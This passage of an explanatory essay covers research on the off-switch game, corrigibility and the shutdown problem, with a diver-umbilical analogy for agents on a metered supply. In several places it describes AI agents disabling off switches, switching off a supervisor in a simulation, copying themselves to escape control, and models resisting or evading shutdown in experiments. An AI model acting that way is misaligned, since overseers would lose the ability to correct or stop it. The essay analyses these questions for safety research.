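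The stakes matter as much as the agent's confidence. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, with a 1% chance that it is worth −10. It should stop deferring once the person errs more than 1% of the time. If the bad outcome is −500 instead, it should defer until the person errs about a third of the time. An agent that takes a small chance of disaster seriously therefore has a good reason to ask, even when it is nearly sure.

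Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain is

Δ = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. More doubt raises *σ*² and favours deferring, while an erratic person has a low *s*. But an operator can't simply make the agent doubt everything, because an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less of value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

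*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little error in a user's answers can make asking worse than acting at once. In its example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel for its user and thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if the answer is always accurate. If the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is the worse choice. A noisy channel could make the answer misleading, and so could an attacker who plants a stop order. A signature on genuine orders therefore gives this kind of agent a better reason to obey them.

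Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that asking must also carry no penalty. In the example with the 60% chance, the agent should still ask if the delay lowers its payoff by less than 4. If it were 90% sure, acting would yield 8 and asking 9, so a delay that lowered the payoff by more than 1 would make asking worse than acting. A queue for human answers, like the one that held up Waymo's cars, can therefore remove the agent's reason to ask even when the answers are good.

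The person must also be the agent's only source of information about *U*. Otherwise, the agent might do better to disable the switch, learn about *U* elsewhere, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as a third condition for deference, besides well-founded doubt and a reasonably rational person. An agent that can read its operator's email may well have another source.

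### If the agent's beliefs are wrong

All of this assumes that the programmers gave the agent sound beliefs about what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if they didn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework that the off-switch game comes from.)

In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the agent value the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty agent is still uncertain, but the risky action looks better to it either way, so it ignores any order to do something else. This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so the person loses on average whatever orders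 they give.

An off switch helps only if it works whatever the agent has concluded, because the faulty agent would ignore an order to shut down too if it could choose whether to obey. With a switch that always works, the person gets 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the agent down if it takes the risky path. But if the agent can find a path on which the switch doesn't work, the person loses on average again.

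*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, replies that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. That is true, but Carey's point is about how much has to be right for a method to work. An agent that defers because of its beliefs needs a sound model of everything people might care about, while a forced shutdown needs one small, checked module. A gateway can be such a module, but in Carey's last case the agent gets around it.

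### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raised a similar doubt before the off-switch game existed. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. A corrigible agent also doesn't deceive its makers, tends to repair a broken off switch or at least report it, and makes sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

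They argue that uncertainty about goals is not enough to make an agent accept being turned off. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. In the off-switch game, the agent would accept being turned off because it treats a stop order as evidence that its action was bad. The programmers still have to build in that interpretation correctly, so Carey's objection applies here too.

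Soares and colleagues examined another approach, which makes the agent indifferent to its off switch. If someone presses the switch, the agent receives a bonus equal to what it would have expected to earn otherwise. It then has no reason to sacrifice anything, either to prevent a shutdown or to keep shutdown possible. For example, if it writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight delay to make the machines respond to the switch. The agent in the off-switch game does better here, since it would sacrifice something to keep its switch.

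Indifference can also lead to strange behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses its own off switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the bonus for a shutdown would rise to 10, and the agent would get 10 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

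*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward can't meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of situations, including ones where it can tamper with the reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an alternative from Nayebi that ranks goals in strict order, so that no amount of success at a lower goal can outweigh a higher one. This approach doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

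In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that these requirements conflict under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences. For example, an agent that discovers facts should be patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 later. The same patience makes it willing to give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101 later.

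Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on the ground and still drop it when told to. A request to stop also suggests that carrying on could end badly. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only if the agent cares what the person wants and trusts the person's judgement to some extent. Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm this by training. An agent that has learned not to block the button in tests may have learned to avoid only the tricks that the tests covered.

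Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In one puzzle, pressing a button gives the agent three extra moves, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary trained agent presses it, while an agent trained Thornley's way would ideally press it only half the time. This loss matters when a longer run would help people. But a metered agent isn't supposed to extend its own run, so its operator might mind the loss less than Thorstad does.

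### Why a diver stays on the line

Divers also reason about their umbilicals. They follow them back, clear snags and respond to alarms. Occasionally a diver cuts the line, as the Norma's diver did to escape the propeller.

In the off-switch game, an agent that disables the switch loses only a person's advice. A diver who leaves the tether also loses supplies, which are the main reason to stay attached. Let *K* be the value an agent loses by giving up such supplies. Acting off the tether then yields E[*U*] − *K*, while the value of deferring stays the same. For an action worth +10 or −10, the table shows how often the person has to be wrong before leaving the tether is the best choice.

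| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Leaving costs nothing | Leaving costs 3 | Leaving costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Over 40% | Never the best choice | Never the best choice |
| 90% | Over 10% | Over 40% | Never the best choice |
| 100% | Any errors at all | Over 30% | Never the best choice |

A diver at depth is well beyond the right-hand column, and would lose so much by leaving that the supervisor's judgement hardly affects the decision. An agent with an equally good second supply is in the left-hand column, where its only reason to stay on the line is its own doubt. An operator who blocks other supplies moves the agent to the right, which makes leaving harder and weakens the reason to try, even for an agent that is sure it knows best.

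The effect is smaller near the end of a job. An agent that needs only one more call to finish loses little by giving up its supply after that call, whereas a diver who has finished working still needs gas for the whole trip back.

The table also assumes that the agent shares the person's aims. If it has different aims, advice about what the person wants may be useless to it, and it stays under control only if the supply or some other reward is valuable enough. In a toy simulation from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), an agent earns rewards for itself and for serving a supervisor's requests. When the reward for serving her falls below about 82% of its own reward, the agent does better by switching her off.

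An agent's reason to resist being stopped can also depend on what happens afterwards. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses an agent that values people's power to reach their goals. In one numerical example, the agent enables a pause button but not a destroy button, provided people are unlikely to pause it at any given step. This is probably because a paused agent can help again later. Closing a metered line usually only pauses the agent, so this kind of agent would have less reason to resist it than to resist deletion.

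### Which differences rest on evidence

Leaving the umbilical at depth is known to be dangerous for a diver, because bailout gas lasts only minutes there. The danger is much smaller in shallow water, where a diver on bailout gas may be able to surface directly.

The RSIGym run with the unmetered model calls also gives a little evidence that an agent can find another supply, but it doesn't show that the agent weighed the gain against the value of staying under control. The claim that a confident agent would leave because the gain outweighs that value applies to an idealised agent that always maximises expected value. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously makes them follow such a rule. In the shutdown experiments, changing the wording was often enough to make models comply instead of resisting. The game doesn't explain this unless the wording changed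 what the models thought the person wanted.

An operator can start a second agent from the same saved files, which nobody can do with a diver. The claim that an agent would copy itself to escape its tether rests mostly on argument. Thornley lists copying to new servers among the ways an agent might avoid shutdown, but not as a measured result. The closest case among the shutdown reports is the OpenAI model that moved itself to a new environment after a researcher gave it the missing key. If an agent did leave a copy running elsewhere, switching off the original would no longer guarantee a result of 0 in the game.

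The same RSIGym run gives some support to the claim that an agent may know its limits better than its operator. But divers can also know more than the surface crew, as the two North Sea divers did when their supervisor trusted his gauges. They could do little with that knowledge except report it and open their bailout valves, whereas an agent with a second supply could act on what it knows.

Garber and colleagues prove that private knowledge can make it wrong for an agent to defer to a person, even one who reasons perfectly. In their example, an agent has file-deletion code that works only on the old version of the user's operating system or only on the new one. The agent knows which one, and the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

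| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the agent asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result there is −1. This result is a theorem about a model in which the agent has private knowledge, so it doesn't show how often real agents have such knowledge.

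The problem disappears if the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, because the user can then make every decision without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that a limited communication channel can make the best agent defer less often than it would with no channel. An operator who adds a short status message to each request should therefore check whether the agent still asks as often.
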